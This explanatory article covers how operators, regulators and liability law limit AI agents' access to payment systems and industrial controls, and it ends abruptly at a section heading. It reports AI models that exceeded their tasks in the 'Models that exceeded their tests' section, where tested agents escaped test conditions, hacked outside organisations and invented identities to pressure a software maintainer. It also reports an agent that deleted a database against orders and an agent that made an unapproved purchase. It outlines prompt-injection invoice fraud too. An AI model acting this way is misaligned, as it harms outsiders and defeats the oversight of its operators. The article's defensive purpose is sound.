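# Safety, regulatory and liability limits on which interfaces AI systems may use

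## What does it mean to give an AI system access to an interface?

An interface is a point at which software can read from another system or act on it. Examples include web pages, the control panel of a pump, and APIs (application programming interfaces), which are sets of commands that a program offers to other programs. An actuator, the part of a machine that turns a signal into movement, is also an interface. A bank's payment system usually has several interfaces, such as a website for customers, an API for companies' accounting software, and a terminal for staff. To have the bank move money, a person or an AI system has to use one of them.

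Most AI systems that act through interfaces are built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. The model becomes part of an AI agent when it is given interfaces and a goal, and chooses its own steps towards that goal. The operator is the organisation that runs the agent and decides what it may do. An operator can grant read access, which is permission to see a system's data without changing anything, or write access, which is permission to change the system's state, for example by sending an order, a payment or a command.

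A language model alone has neither. It can explain how to pay a bill, down to the fields on the bank's form, and no money moves. As Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, observe, being able to put an action into words gives a system no power to carry it out. The way developers connect models to other software makes the gap concrete. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers who build on the company's Claude models, sets out the steps:

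1. The programmer writes a list of operations, known as tools, and the form of input that each one takes.
2. The model receives this list together with the user's message. If an operation fits the task, the model's output is a structured request, such as the name of a payment tool with an amount and an account number.
3. Separate code, which the programmer or in some cases Anthropic runs, picks up the request and executes it.
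4. The result goes back to the model as further input, and the model either makes another request or finishes.

Google describes much the same procedure in the guide to its own models. Limits on access apply at the third step, where the code that receives the request can drop it, hold it for a person to review or pass it on. The target system can still reject a request that is passed on.

Developers are connecting agents to more tools that can act on outside systems. In *How are AI agents used?*, a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, Stein (2026) sorted 177,436 publicly available agent tools into those that read data, those that analyse it and those that act on an outside system. Action tools rose from 27% of total use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Stein estimated use from downloads, so the figures show what developers installed and only roughly what agents did.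 Much of the rise came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. These are harder to restrict than a tool built for one job, because an agent with a browser can use whatever each website offers the logged-in user.

### Four degrees of access

Take an AI agent that handles supplier invoices for a company. The company can give it access in four degrees.

| Degree | What the agent does with an invoice | Write access it needs | What a mistake looks like |
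|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reads | Picks out the supplier, the amount and the due date | None | A wrong figure in a summary |
| 2. Proposes | Drafts a payment, which a clerk then makes | Drafts only | A bad draft that the clerk may or may not catch |
| 3. Pays after approval | Sends the payment once a person agrees | Payments, behind an approval step | A wrong payment that somebody approved |
| 4. Pays alone | Sends the payment without asking anyone | Payments, usually up to a limit | A wrong payment that nobody saw beforehand |

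Published scales of autonomy differ in detail but follow a similar progression. The levels in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) are observing, recommending, acting after approval, acting alone within bounds, and delegating authority to other agents. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes the progression from the user's side. At the lowest level, the user directs the work and calls on the agent for particular subtasks. Near the top, the user only approves consequential actions, and at the highest level the user watches the logs and has an emergency off switch.

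Degrees of access apply to individual actions, so one agent can have several at once. Microsoft sells an invoice agent as part of Business Central, its accounting software. According to Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent*, the agent monitors a mailbox, extracts the data from each invoice and drafts the purchase document without asking anybody. It needs a person's approval before it creates a record for a new supplier or turns a draft into a purchase invoice. It posts the invoice to the company's accounts only after a person has explicitly agreed. The agent can therefore move from the first degree of access to the third within minutes while processing a single invoice.

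The fourth degree is also in commercial use. Ramp, which sells software for managing company spending, has an agent that checks employees' expenses. Ramp's *Use Policy Agent for approvals* explains how a customer sets the conditions under which the agent may approve an expense alone and when it must pass the decision to a person. *Top Agentic AI Use Cases For AP Automation In 2026*, by the research and advisory firm Forrester, reports that in specific uses companies already let AI carry out accounts payable work from end to end with minimal human intervention, but that maturity varies widely between processes.

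It is hard to establish how common each degree is across the economy. The best figures come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which drew on a sample of 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions. But a Claude model classified the calls with a limited view of the customers' systems. Software engineering also made up nearly half of the calls, so the figures are a fair guide to how programmers use agents but a poor guide to how finance departments use them.

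### Reaching a system and having permission to act in it

An agent at the third degree, which pays after approval, has the means to make a payment, while an agent at the second degree can only propose one. Preventing unapproved payments at the third degree therefore depends entirely on whatever holds the agent back until approval arrives.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguish affordances from permissions in *The Loss of Control Playbook*. An affordance is a resource or opening in the agent's surroundings through which it could affect the world, such as an internet connection, an email account or a way to run code. A permission is an authorisation to use an affordance in a certain way. In their example, an agent may be able to reach a social media site and read the posts but lack permission to publish any. It may also have permission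 to publish but no route to the site, so it cannot use the permission. For the invoice agent, the connection to the payment system is the affordance, and permissions determine whether the agent may view, draft or release payments there.

Stix and colleagues advise operators to ask first whether the task needs a given affordance. If it does, the operator should consider every action the affordance would make possible, then use permissions to allow only those the task requires, a rule security engineers call least privilege. Affordances that can generate new permissions deserve particular suspicion. For example, an agent that can create cloud accounts and manage their credentials may be able to raise its own privileges.

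A credential is a password, key or digital token that identifies the caller to the receiving system. Most business software looks up the account behind the credential and lets the agent do whatever that account allows, regardless of the agent's instructions. The payments company BILL, for example, lets its customers set up approval rules for outgoing payments, but a user with the Administrator role can pay a bill regardless of the rules and of whether anyone has approved it. If an operator instructs an agent to wait for approval but connects it through an administrator's account, the agent is still of the fourth degree, because the software will not stop it from paying an unapproved bill.

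Microsoft gives its invoice agent a separate user identity, and an administrator assigns its permissions. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview (preview)* describes the agent opening pages, choosing buttons and filling in fields much as an employee would, with no fixed sequence of steps. Nobody can list in advance every screen it will visit, so it matters more that an administrator can decide what its account can change. The separate identity also means that the records distinguish the agent's entries from a clerk's.

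### Pre-set limits and reversibility

A pre-set limit is a bound that something outside the AI system enforces by blocking actions before they take effect. For example, the company's payment software might block any payment above €2,000 from the invoice agent, or any transfer to an account not already on the supplier list. Such a limit works even if the model has misread the invoice or a fraudster has hidden instructions in it. An instruction telling the agent to stay under €2,000 is much weaker, because it works only as long as the model follows it.

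Stix and colleagues recount two incidents that show the weakness. In one, an AI system deleted an entire database after its user had told it not to modify the code. In the other, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, Operator, bought goods for a user who had asked it only to find the cheapest option. OpenAI had trained Operator to ask for consent before purchases and other irreversible actions, but the training failed on that occasion. The shop's checkout accepted the order like any other.

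How much harm such a failure does depends on whether anyone can undo the action. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, divide write access by reversibility. Drafts, pending records and editable fields are easy to correct, while final submissions, changes to authoritative records and payments are hard to correct. Reversing a submitted filing, for example, may require a formal cancellation or an appeal. On their account, reversibility is a property of the action itself and depends on how the tool works and how difficult a reversal is in practice, regardless of who authorised the action. A manager's approval does not make a transfer to a fraudster's account any easier to recover.

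Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil (2026) are less strict in *Separating Capability from Permission*. The middle level of their scale lets an agent act if a person approves the action, if someone can reverse it, or if the damage can be limited in some other way. They warn that reversibility varies greatly by application: a coding agent's change to a software repository counts as reversible, while a control command to an industrial chemical process does not. The rule is workable, but it treats approval and reversibility as substitutes, even though approval makes a mistake less likely to go through and reversibility reduces the harm from one that does. A prudent company would want some of each for a payment to a new supplier, so Safin and Balta's approach of keeping the two apart seems better.

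Their argument also suggests that the more independently an agent works, the fewer hard-to-undo actions it should be able to take, because a person has fewer chances to correct it. An agent with only read access can run all night unattended. An agent that can make final changes may still be acceptable if a person triggers each step. Wide write access with little supervision is the hardest combination to justify, though it would also bring most of the savings. Operators can ease this trade-off by making an action reversible for a while, for instance by leaving payments pending until the next morning so that a clerk can cancel them.

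In Anthropic's sample, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This is reassuring about agents' ordinary work, but the figure counts each action equally, regardless of how large its effects were.

### Three sources of limits

Limits on access can come from the operator's own prudence, from regulation or from liability.

Companies can restrict what an AI system does out of caution, even when no law requires it. Zheng and colleagues point out that companies restrict human staff in the same way, since an employee who is able to do a task may still need a superior's approval. Their rule for AI agents is that a company should allow no more autonomy than it is prepared to answer for. Many of these controls are older than AI agents and also apply to people. For example, Ramp's *Bill Pay approvals* describes a setting that stops employees from approving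 bills they entered themselves. The business owner can turn it on or off.

*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2023) defines regulation as all binding legal rules that aim to influence behaviour for a public purpose, whether a legislature or an agency made them. A rule can restrict an AI agent without mentioning AI. Schuett advises lawmakers not to use the term "AI" to define what a regulation covers, because existing definitions are vague and include many harmless systems. He recommends naming the sources of risk instead, such as the ability to interact physically with the environment.

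Liability is the legal duty to bear the cost of a harm. It doesn't forbid anything in advance, but an operator who expects to pay for an agent's errors may still withhold access to an interface, and an insurer may require the operator to do so.

Safety, regulation and liability can each lead to the same restriction. Suppose the invoice agent may not pay a new supplier until an employee has phoned the supplier to confirm the bank account. A finance director worried about forged invoices might adopt this rule voluntarily. A legislature might impose it on every public body. Or a court might hold a company that skipped the call responsible for the loss from a misdirected payment, and the company's lawyers would then ask for the rule. Microsoft builds a similar restriction into its product. When the agent creates a supplier record, the record stays blocked until a person unblocks it, because companies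 usually confirm new suppliers and their bank accounts by phone, and in many places they must do so to pass an audit.

The agent has the same permissions in all three versions, but they differ in who can lift the restriction and how quickly. The finance director can lift it this afternoon if the agent proves reliable. The public body has to wait for the legislature, however good the agent becomes. The company that fears a lawsuit can lift it at any time if it is willing to accept liability for the consequences.

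### Limits on access and limits on the model

Developers also restrict models directly. They can leave dangerous material out of the training data, which limits what a model knows, or train it to refuse certain requests, which limits what it will say. These restrictions apply to every customer who uses the model, whereas limits on access apply to a single deployment and don't change the model itself. For example, one company's agent may only be allowed to read invoices, while another company's agent, running on the same model, may be allowed to pay them.

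Neither kind of limit can replace the other. A model that refuses every request to help with fraud may still pay a forged invoice if the forgery is convincing and the agent has write access. Removing write access stops the agent from paying the invoice itself, but the agent may still report that the invoice is in order, and a clerk with permission to pay it may act on that report. Sienicki and Sienicki make the same point about databases, where an agent with read-only access cannot alter the records, but its output may still influence people or feed into systems with broader permissions.

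## How do operators decide how much access an AI agent should have?

Where no law settles the matter, a company that considers letting an AI agent pay its invoices has to compare what the agent would save with what its mistakes would cost. The basic rule is to grant write access when

*gain per action > (probability of an error × loss from an error) + cost of controls per action*

Suppose the agent saves $3 of a clerk's time on each invoice and sends one wrong payment in every 10,000. If the average wrong payment is $40,000 and the company never gets it back, the expected loss is $40,000 ÷ 10,000, or $4 per invoice. The company would lose an average of $1 per invoice, so a clerk should keep making the payments. Suppose instead that the payment software blocks any payment by the agent above $2,000. A wrong payment then costs at most $2,000, the expected loss falls to at most $0.20 per invoice,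 and at least $2.80 of the saving remains to cover the cost of controls.

The cap reduces the savings from using the agent, because clerks must still pay the larger invoices. If a fifth of invoices exceed $2,000, the agent pays 8,000 out of every 10,000, and the company gains $22,400 before the cost of controls. Without the cap, the agent would pay all 10,000 invoices and the company would lose $10,000.

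Controls often cost about the same regardless of volume. If they cost $15,000 a year, a company whose agent pays 8,000 invoices a year spends about $1.90 per invoice on them and still gains from using the agent. A company whose agent pays 2,000 spends $7.50 per invoice and would do better to keep the clerk, even with the same agent and error rate.

Clerks also pay forged invoices, so the relevant probability is the agent's error rate minus the clerk's. The loss is whatever the company cannot recover, so an overpayment to a regular supplier who will refund it counts for much less than the same sum sent to a fraudster. The company counts harm to other people only to the extent that it expects to pay for it, which depends on liability law.

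### Where the average misleads

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but one agent reads every invoice in the same way. A clerk who misreads one invoice will probably read the next one correctly. If a large supplier changes its invoice layout and the agent picks up the wrong bank account, it may repeat the mistake on all 300 of that supplier's invoices in one night. At $2,000 each, those payments total $600,000, even though none exceeds the cap and the error rate over three million invoices is still one in 10,000. A company that can absorb an occasional $2,000 loss may not survive 300 at once, so it also needs a limit on the agent's total daily payments.

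Errors can also be correlated across companies. In a foreword to the Dubai Financial Services Authority (DFSA) paper *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026), Bryan Zhang of the Cambridge Digital Innovation and Regulation Initiative points out that firms with different direct suppliers may unknowingly depend on the same models, infrastructure and identity services. No single firm can fully assess that risk from its own records.

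An error rate measured on honest invoices does not predict losses from fraud, because a fraudster chooses which invoice to send. The fraudster can forge an invoice or include text that the model mistakes for instructions from its operator, an attack known as prompt injection. Once a method works, the agent will almost certainly pay each further invoice that uses it, and the fraudster will set each amount slightly below the cap. In *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security chiefs, OpenAI advises companies to treat whatever an agent retrieves as untrusted and to make sure that this content cannot authorise a consequential action by itself.

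Companies also rarely know the error rate when they start. Suppose the agent processes 1,000 test invoices without a mistake. An agent that gets 3 invoices in 1,000 wrong would still have about a 5% chance of such a clean run. At the usual 95% confidence level, then, the test rules out only error rates above 3 in 1,000. With a $2,000 cap, that rate would mean an expected loss of $6 per invoice, twice the saving. In general, a clean run of *n* trials rules out error rates above roughly 3/*n*. The less a mistake can cost, the higher the error rate the company can tolerate, and the less testing it needs:

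| Loss from one wrong payment | Error rate at which the $3 saving disappears | Error-free test invoices needed |
|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | 1 in 13,333 | About 40,000 |
| $2,000 | 1 in 667 | About 2,000 |
| $500 | 1 in 167 | About 500 |

The last column matches the first only because the saving is $3. These figures leave out the cost of controls, and they hold only if somebody would notice a mistake during the test and later invoices resemble the test invoices. Even so, they show why staged access is appealing. A company can begin with a $500 cap after a few weeks of testing, then use the agent's record on the invoices it pays as evidence for a higher cap. Some of that evidence no longer applies when the agent changes. OpenAI recommends a fresh review whenever an agent gains new tools, data or autonomy, and a new version of the underlying model is an equally good reason for one.

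An agent can cause harm without making a wrong payment. In an example from OpenAI, an invoice agent notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The vendor and amount may be within the agent's limits, but nobody authorised it to commit the company to a contract. Read access is also risky, because an agent may disclose confidential records it reads, and nobody can reliably undo a disclosure.

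OpenAI suggests that companies identify the most consequential outcome an agent could produce before anyone else has to make a decision. For rare, large losses, this is a better guide than the expected-loss rule because a company can identify that outcome without knowing any probabilities. If the company could not bear the worst outcome, it should reduce the agent's access even if the average outcome looks favourable.

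### Models that exceeded their tests

Several incidents in the summer of 2026 gave operators reason to doubt that a model's training will keep it within its task. According to UKTN's *NCSC concerned over ‘unsanctioned actions’ of frontier AI models* (2026), models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped the conditions of their tests, reached the internet and hacked organisations. Infosecurity Magazine reported in August that OpenAI had tightened its safeguards after an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators suspected a stunt to advertise the models' power. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which does not sell models, made that harder to believe a few days later when it disclosed similar behaviour in its own tests.

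AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers a cyber security exercise that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions in total against real people and organisations unconnected to the exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

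An operator cannot use 10 in 122 as a general error rate. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. Some task instructions wrongly implied that the exercise had no legitimate solution. The runs were not independent, since one agent left public messages that later agents found and used. But agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the exercise as intended. AISI hadn't told them to leave outsiders alone, because it was not clear at the time that models trained to behave as their developers intend needed such an instruction.

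When AISI published the report, it was not certain when the agents had understood that they were acting in the real world, or how far they had believed they were in a fictional test. This matters little to an operator, because the people and organisations the agents targeted were real either way.

India's national agency for computer security incidents, CERT-In, reported similar cases in a notice of 15 October 2026, published in its *Advisories*. It said AI developers had disclosed several cases in which models under evaluation exceeded their tasks and reached the live systems of Indian organisations. The models got in through conventional weaknesses, such as exposed credentials, and read business records, some containing personal data. None of the affected organisations had noticed.

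AISI concluded that good containment should not depend on a model choosing not to test its boundaries. Training can lower the probability of an error, but nobody yet measures well how much. A limit outside the model caps the loss an error can cause, and the company can check that the limit works by trying to break it.

### Controls outside the model

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded to the incidents on 20 August 2026 with interim advice for organisations that build or run agents. It told them not to rely solely on safeguards built into a model or the software around it (Mascellino, 2026, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*). Most of the controls it recommends are long-standing practice in computer security.

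Least privilege applies to time as well as scope. The NCSC's earlier advice, from May, was to grant access for the shortest time possible, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. OpenAI describes one way to do this. When somebody starts a task, the system issues a digital token that records who asked for the work and what it may involve. The agent's software exchanges this token for narrower credentials, each of which works for one system and soon expires. The invoice agent might receive a credential that lets it submit payments only until it has finished the evening's batch, so a stolen copy would not work the next morning.

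Permissions that were safe at first can become unsafe. A connection that only reads data today may gain a write function in the vendor's next update, so OpenAI advises companies to block new functions until the person responsible has reviewed them. Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous in combination. For example, an agent that can both read confidential files and send email to outsiders can leak those files.

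If the invoice agent logs in with a clerk's account, the company can't lock it out without locking out the clerk. The NCSC therefore recommends a distinct identity for every agent. OpenAI says records should link each action to the agent, the task and the person who started it. It also recommends storing long-lived credentials outside the text that the model processes, which prevents a prompt injection from tricking the model into revealing them.

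An allowlist names the destinations an agent may reach and blocks all others. For payments, it could be a list of confirmed supplier accounts, which would stop a payment to a fraudster's new account however convincing the forged invoice was. The agent should not be able to edit the list, because a fraudster could then trick it into adding the new account before paying. For network connections, the NCSC recommends blocking everything by default where possible and allowing only the connections that the task requires. Turner adds in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that a person should approve any connection outside the agreed limits.

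A permitted destination can still be a problem if the agent can do several things there. AISI had given its agents internet access so they could download tools, but the agents also used it to approach strangers. An allowlist that included a code-sharing site would have prevented only part of this, because users can post on such sites as well as download from them. The NCSC also suggests service-aware proxies, intermediaries that can interpret the traffic to a particular service. Such a proxy could let an agent download code but block it from posting any.

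A cap on an agent's actions works best when it is enforced in the system that carries them out. OpenAI, for example, advises companies to enforce payment thresholds in the payment system. If the threshold is instead in the code that connects the agent to that system, an agent that finds another route, such as the bank's website, can get around it. The company should also limit total payments per supplier and per day, because a fraudster who suspects a $2,000 cap can split a $10,000 invoice into five smaller ones.

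A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that restricts which files, programs and network connections an agent can use. If the invoice agent opened a malicious attachment, a sandbox would keep it from spreading to the company's other computers. It would not prevent a wrong payment, because the agent makes payments through a connection the sandbox has to leave open. AISI's agents did not break out of their sandbox but used the internet connection AISI had provided. The institute now requires staff to justify such a connection instead of granting it by default.

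Agents can also break out of sandboxes, and the NCSC warns that they may find weaknesses in the controls around them. It recommends keeping the agent, its supporting systems and the model on separate infrastructure where possible, so that a single weakness exposes less.

OpenAI explains that shutting off an agent requires both stopping the program and cancelling its credentials. Stopping the program may leave a valid token in another system, and cancelling the credentials doesn't halt work already under way. The NCSC advises organisations to make sure they can halt an agent immediately, if necessary by cutting its network access and its link to the model. If the agent was processing invoices, halting it may leave some half processed, and the company then has to work out which payments went through before anyone resumes the batch.

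A shut-off works only if somebody notices that something is wrong. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the agents' activity had begun three days earlier. An invoice agent that sends ten payments a minute, each of up to $2,000, could send $1.2 million in an hour. A daily limit of $20,000 would stop it after ten payments of that size, even if nobody had noticed a problem. Companies still need a shut-off because no set of caps and lists will cover every kind of failure, but some of the loss has usually occurred by the time they use it.

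### Official advice on how much autonomy to grant

The NCSC advises organisations to start with how much autonomy the task requires. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) describes three degrees, from an agent that only makes suggestions to one that acts alone. The more freely the agent acts, the stronger the other controls have to be. The organisation then works out what could go wrong with the agent's instructions, tools and network connections, and chooses its controls accordingly. For higher-risk work, the NCSC wants a named person responsible for the agent, real-time monitoring and the ability to intervene. This approach follows the same reasoning as the basic rule but without numbers, so it suits organisations that cannot estimate an error rate.

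Some tasks do not need an agent. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom recommend that, for repetitive tasks, organisations consider lower-risk solutions, which may include abolishing a process that brings little value. If a company's suppliers all send invoices in one electronic format, ordinary software can match them to orders. That software will stop when an invoice falls outside its rules, whereas an agent might try to find a way round the problem. ASD's ACSC (2026) advises organisations that do want agents to introduce them gradually and limit them to low-risk tasks. In its May advice, the NCSC told organisations not to deploy an agent that they cannot understand, monitor or contain.

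India's agency, CERT-In, is more restrictive about important actions. In a blueprint for defending against AI-assisted attacks, CERT-In (2026) recommends that organisations restrict fully autonomous critical actions, define each agent's boundaries and permissions, and provide an override and an emergency shutdown. In November, it followed with guidelines for security audits of AI systems, which sort the systems into four risk tiers. According to Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* (2026), small firms and startups get no exemptions or relaxed standards for high-risk and critical systems. A good argument for this is that a small firm's agent can do as much harm to outsiders as a large firm's. But fixed costs are a bigger burden for small firms, so uniform requirements will probably lead more of them to keep doing the work manually.

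Little of this advice is binding. The NCSC's is interim, and formal guidance will replace it. Hindustan Times reports that CERT-In's audit guidelines do not name the legal provision behind them, the date they take effect or the consequences of ignoring them. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency released *Securing Agentic AI* (2026), an addendum to its guidelines on AI systems, for public consultation in June. Guidance for industrial control systems, such as those in power stations, is separate.

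In its paper, the DFSA asks the firms it supervises whether they control the outcomes they intend as well as the actions they permit. The test is demanding, but firms don't have to meet it, because the DFSA describes the paper as neither guidance nor policy. An allowlist and a cap control only actions. The invoice agent that renewed a subscription would have paid an approved vendor an approved amount and still have failed the test. To pass it, the company would have to define the agent's task as paying for goods and services that somebody has already ordered, and have the payment system check each payment against an order.

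## Why may AI advise on a power grid or water works but seldom control it?

A company can cap how much money an invoice agent's mistakes lose, but a wrong command to a pump or circuit breaker can injure people, wreck machinery that takes months to replace, or leave a town without water. Operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor or control physical processes, runs power stations and water works, as well as the heating, fire control and door locks of large buildings.

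Engineers usually map an operational technology (OT) site with the Purdue model, which sorts equipment and networks into levels by how close they are to the physical process. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* applies the model to AI. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its Australian counterpart (ASD's ACSC) issued this guidance with seven partner agencies on 3 December 2025. The table adds examples from an imaginary water works.

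| Level | What it contains | In a water works | AI uses the agencies list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Field devices | Sensors and actuators | Chlorine sensor, dosing valve, pump motor | Source of data for training models and spotting deviations |
| 1. Local controllers | Small industrial computers that regulate one process automatically | The controller that opens the dosing valve when chlorine runs low | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
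| 2. Local supervision | Systems and screens through which staff watch and adjust a process | The control-room display for the treatment line | Models that detect early signs of equipment trouble and alert staff |
| 3. Site-wide supervision | Systems that cover the whole site, including the historian, a database of past readings | Years of pressure and flow data | Models that predict maintenance needs or give operators recommendations |
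| 4 and 5. Business networks | Ordinary corporate IT | Purchasing, planning, billing | Language models and AI agents for business processes, analysis of plant data, threat detection |

Predictive models, which learn from past readings to forecast or classify new ones, are typically used at levels 0 to 3. Large language models are typically used at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. The agencies also list AI at level 1, right next to the machinery, but they mean lightweight models with one narrow job. An error at level 1 can move a valve before anyone sees it, unlike one at level 4, which usually ends up in a report that somebody reads.

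### Four limits on AI in industrial control

CISA and ASD's ACSC are firmest about language models, which should "almost certainly" not make safety decisions in OT because they can produce plausible but false answers. The agencies use "safety" to mean preventing physical harm, so a language model may still summarise a shift log or draft a maintenance plan.

The agencies also do not want AI to have a standing connection into the plant. They prefer a push-based design, in which a computer inside the OT network sends selected readings out to a separate system where the AI runs. If the data has to reach the business network, they recommend one-way transfer through a staging area that the operator audits. The strictest form is a data diode, a device with only a transmitter on the plant's side and only a receiver on the other. The hardware has no return path, so neither a stolen password nor a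 prompt injection can be used to send a command back through it.

One-way transfer means the AI's advice can return to the plant only through a person, who decides whether to change anything. That person can still follow bad advice. The exported data also needs protection, since network diagrams and safety documents would help an attacker plan a more damaging attack.

The agencies advise operators to limit what AI controls directly without a person in the loop, because problems can escalate before staff notice them. They do not advise a ban, but where an AI system updates control logic, they suggest using safety thresholds or readings from alternative sensors to bring in a person when something looks wrong.

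Every process that uses AI should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual operation, and the operator should decide beforehand how badly the AI must perform to trigger the switch. This makes AI more expensive than it looks, because the operator has to maintain the old controls and train staff to use them.

### From predicting a generator failure to shutting the generator down

In a fictional example from CISA and ASD's ACSC, an operator wants a model to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, hoping to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. The model needs past sensor readings and maintenance records, and its false alarms must be rare enough that staff keep paying attention. The risk the agencies name, replacing equipment too early, is modest.

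Their example ends with advice, but the operator could extend the same task step by step towards control:

| Step | Access the AI needs | Who or what should act |
|---|---|---|
| Predict a failure | Read access to exported data | The AI |
| Recommend an inspection | None beyond that | An engineer, through the plant's usual procedure for changes |
| Draft a work order and reserve parts | Write access to business software | The AI, within the company's limits for agents |
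| Lower the generator's output | Write access to the plant's controls | A control-room operator |
| Shut the generator down for repair | Write access to the plant's controls | A control-room operator, in coordination with the grid operator |
| Disconnect it in an emergency | Write access to the protection system | Conventional protection equipment |

An AI system can usually issue a work order but not operate the equipment itself. A rough calculation shows why an operator might set that limit even for a good model. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 generators will fail in the next 30 days. A model that catches 90% of them and raises false alarms for 5% of the healthy ones will flag 9 failing generators and about 50 healthy ones. If each alarm leads to an inspection, preventing nine breakdowns may justify 50 unnecessary visits. But if each alarm shuts a generator down, there will be about 50 needless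 shutdowns, and several at once could leave a region short of power.

A planned shutdown also affects the rest of the grid. In California, the owners of power plants and lines send outage requests to the grid operator, CAISO, whose staff check them against internal systems and simulations. CAISO's *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* explains that all requests could technically flow straight into other systems, but inaccurate ones could cause trouble in real time. CAISO is testing an AI assistant to help staff work through the reports.

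An emergency shutdown relies on fixed limits rather than a prediction. A protection relay compares measurements such as current and voltage with fixed settings and disconnects the generator when they indicate a fault. Engineers can say exactly when the relay will act, although it cannot predict whether a bearing will fail next month.

### What is binding

The joint guidance is voluntary and, according to its disclaimer, does not change existing legal duties. In *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, an Idaho National Laboratory report, Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025) found no widespread regulation of AI in the US electric sector and expected rules to lag behind adoption. The binding limits come mostly from rules that apply to equipment whether or not it contains AI.

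The main cyber security rules for the North American grid are the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, which the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) makes mandatory in the United States. Almost all of them predate generative AI and contain nothing for or against it, according to a February 2026 post on Energy Central, a power industry website. They still affect what AI can access, because they centre on equipment whose failure or misuse would affect the grid within 15 minutes. A maintenance model that only receives exported data will normally fall outside that group and so avoid most of the compliance work. A controller that can open circuit breakers is likely to fall inside it, and at the more important sites the utility then has to restrict who can access it and document changes to its software.

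Coverage is uneven because the standards impose fewer duties on systems that could have little impact on the grid. NERC (2026) found that most of the operational technology used to generate, transmit and balance power now falls outside the medium- and high-impact categories. In March, FERC (2026) issued a rule on security controls for low-impact systems. FERC also acted on changes, effective from 26 May, that allow for virtualization, which means running several simulated computers on one machine. It told NERC to set clear criteria for utilities that claim an exception because their systems cannot meet a requirement.

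Nuclear plants face stricter rules. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long allowed a plant to modify its equipment without prior approval only if the change passes several tests, including that it raises the likelihood of a malfunction no more than minimally. Digital safety systems get special scrutiny because a single software error could disable all the redundant channels at once, and copies of one learned model would have the same weakness. The commission's cyber security guidance describes links that carry data only outward from the networks that hold safety and control systems. The commission has been overhauling its regulations since 2025, so these details may change.

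Functional safety is the part of a plant's safety that depends on control and protection equipment working correctly. The basic standard, IEC 61508, grades each safety function by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. An emergency shutdown rated SIL 1 must fail less than 1 time in 10 when needed, and one rated SIL 3 less than 1 time in 1,000. The standard isn't a law, but regulators and purchase contracts often require it in practice. US workplace safety rules, for example, require plants that hold large amounts of hazardous chemicals to document that their equipment follows recognised good engineering practice. From January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning.

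### Why a learned model is hard to certify

Engineers use component failure rates to calculate how often the hardware in conventional safety equipment will fail. They guard against software errors by writing a precise specification and checking the program against it. A learned model gets its behaviour from data, so there is no full specification to check it against. In the presentation *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, Mariani (2023) lists questions that an assessor then has to settle, such as what counts as a correct output, what range of inputs to evaluate and how to tell when verification is complete.

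More testing is of limited help. The 3/*n* rule for error-free test invoices also applies here, so an assessor who relied on testing alone would need about 3,000 faultless emergency shutdowns to support a SIL 3 rating. A plant with one emergency a year would take about 3,000 years to have that many. Simulated emergencies are much quicker to run, but their results are only as reliable as the simulator.

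CISA and ASD's ACSC describe three further difficulties:

- **Drift.** A model becomes less accurate as the plant departs from the data it learned from, for instance after a change in the production process. Retraining can restore the accuracy, but it also produces a different model, which needs fresh tests.
- **Opacity.** When a model gives a wrong answer, engineers often cannot find out why, which makes it hard to show that they have fixed the fault. Researchers are developing tools that explain a model's outputs, but the agencies consider it an open question whether these would be adequate for OT.
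- **Timing.** A relay may have only a few hundredths of a second to react to a short circuit, and it has to meet that deadline every time. A model in a remote data centre cannot promise this. A small model on a local controller may be fast enough, so timing is a weaker objection to the models at level 1.

ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence* (2024) covers the use of AI inside a safety function. But it has no quantitative mapping from AI to safety integrity levels, as the certification company Nemko notes, so an assessor cannot use it to determine what rating a given set of test results would justify. ISO's earlier report on machinery (2021) covers only machine learning that acts within specified limits.

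ISO/IEC also cover the use of conventional safety functions to safeguard equipment that an AI system controls, which avoids much of the difficulty. If a certified shutdown system keeps the equipment safe whatever the model does, nobody has to certify the model to the same standard. Most real cases of AI in direct control work roughly this way.

### Where machine learning does control equipment

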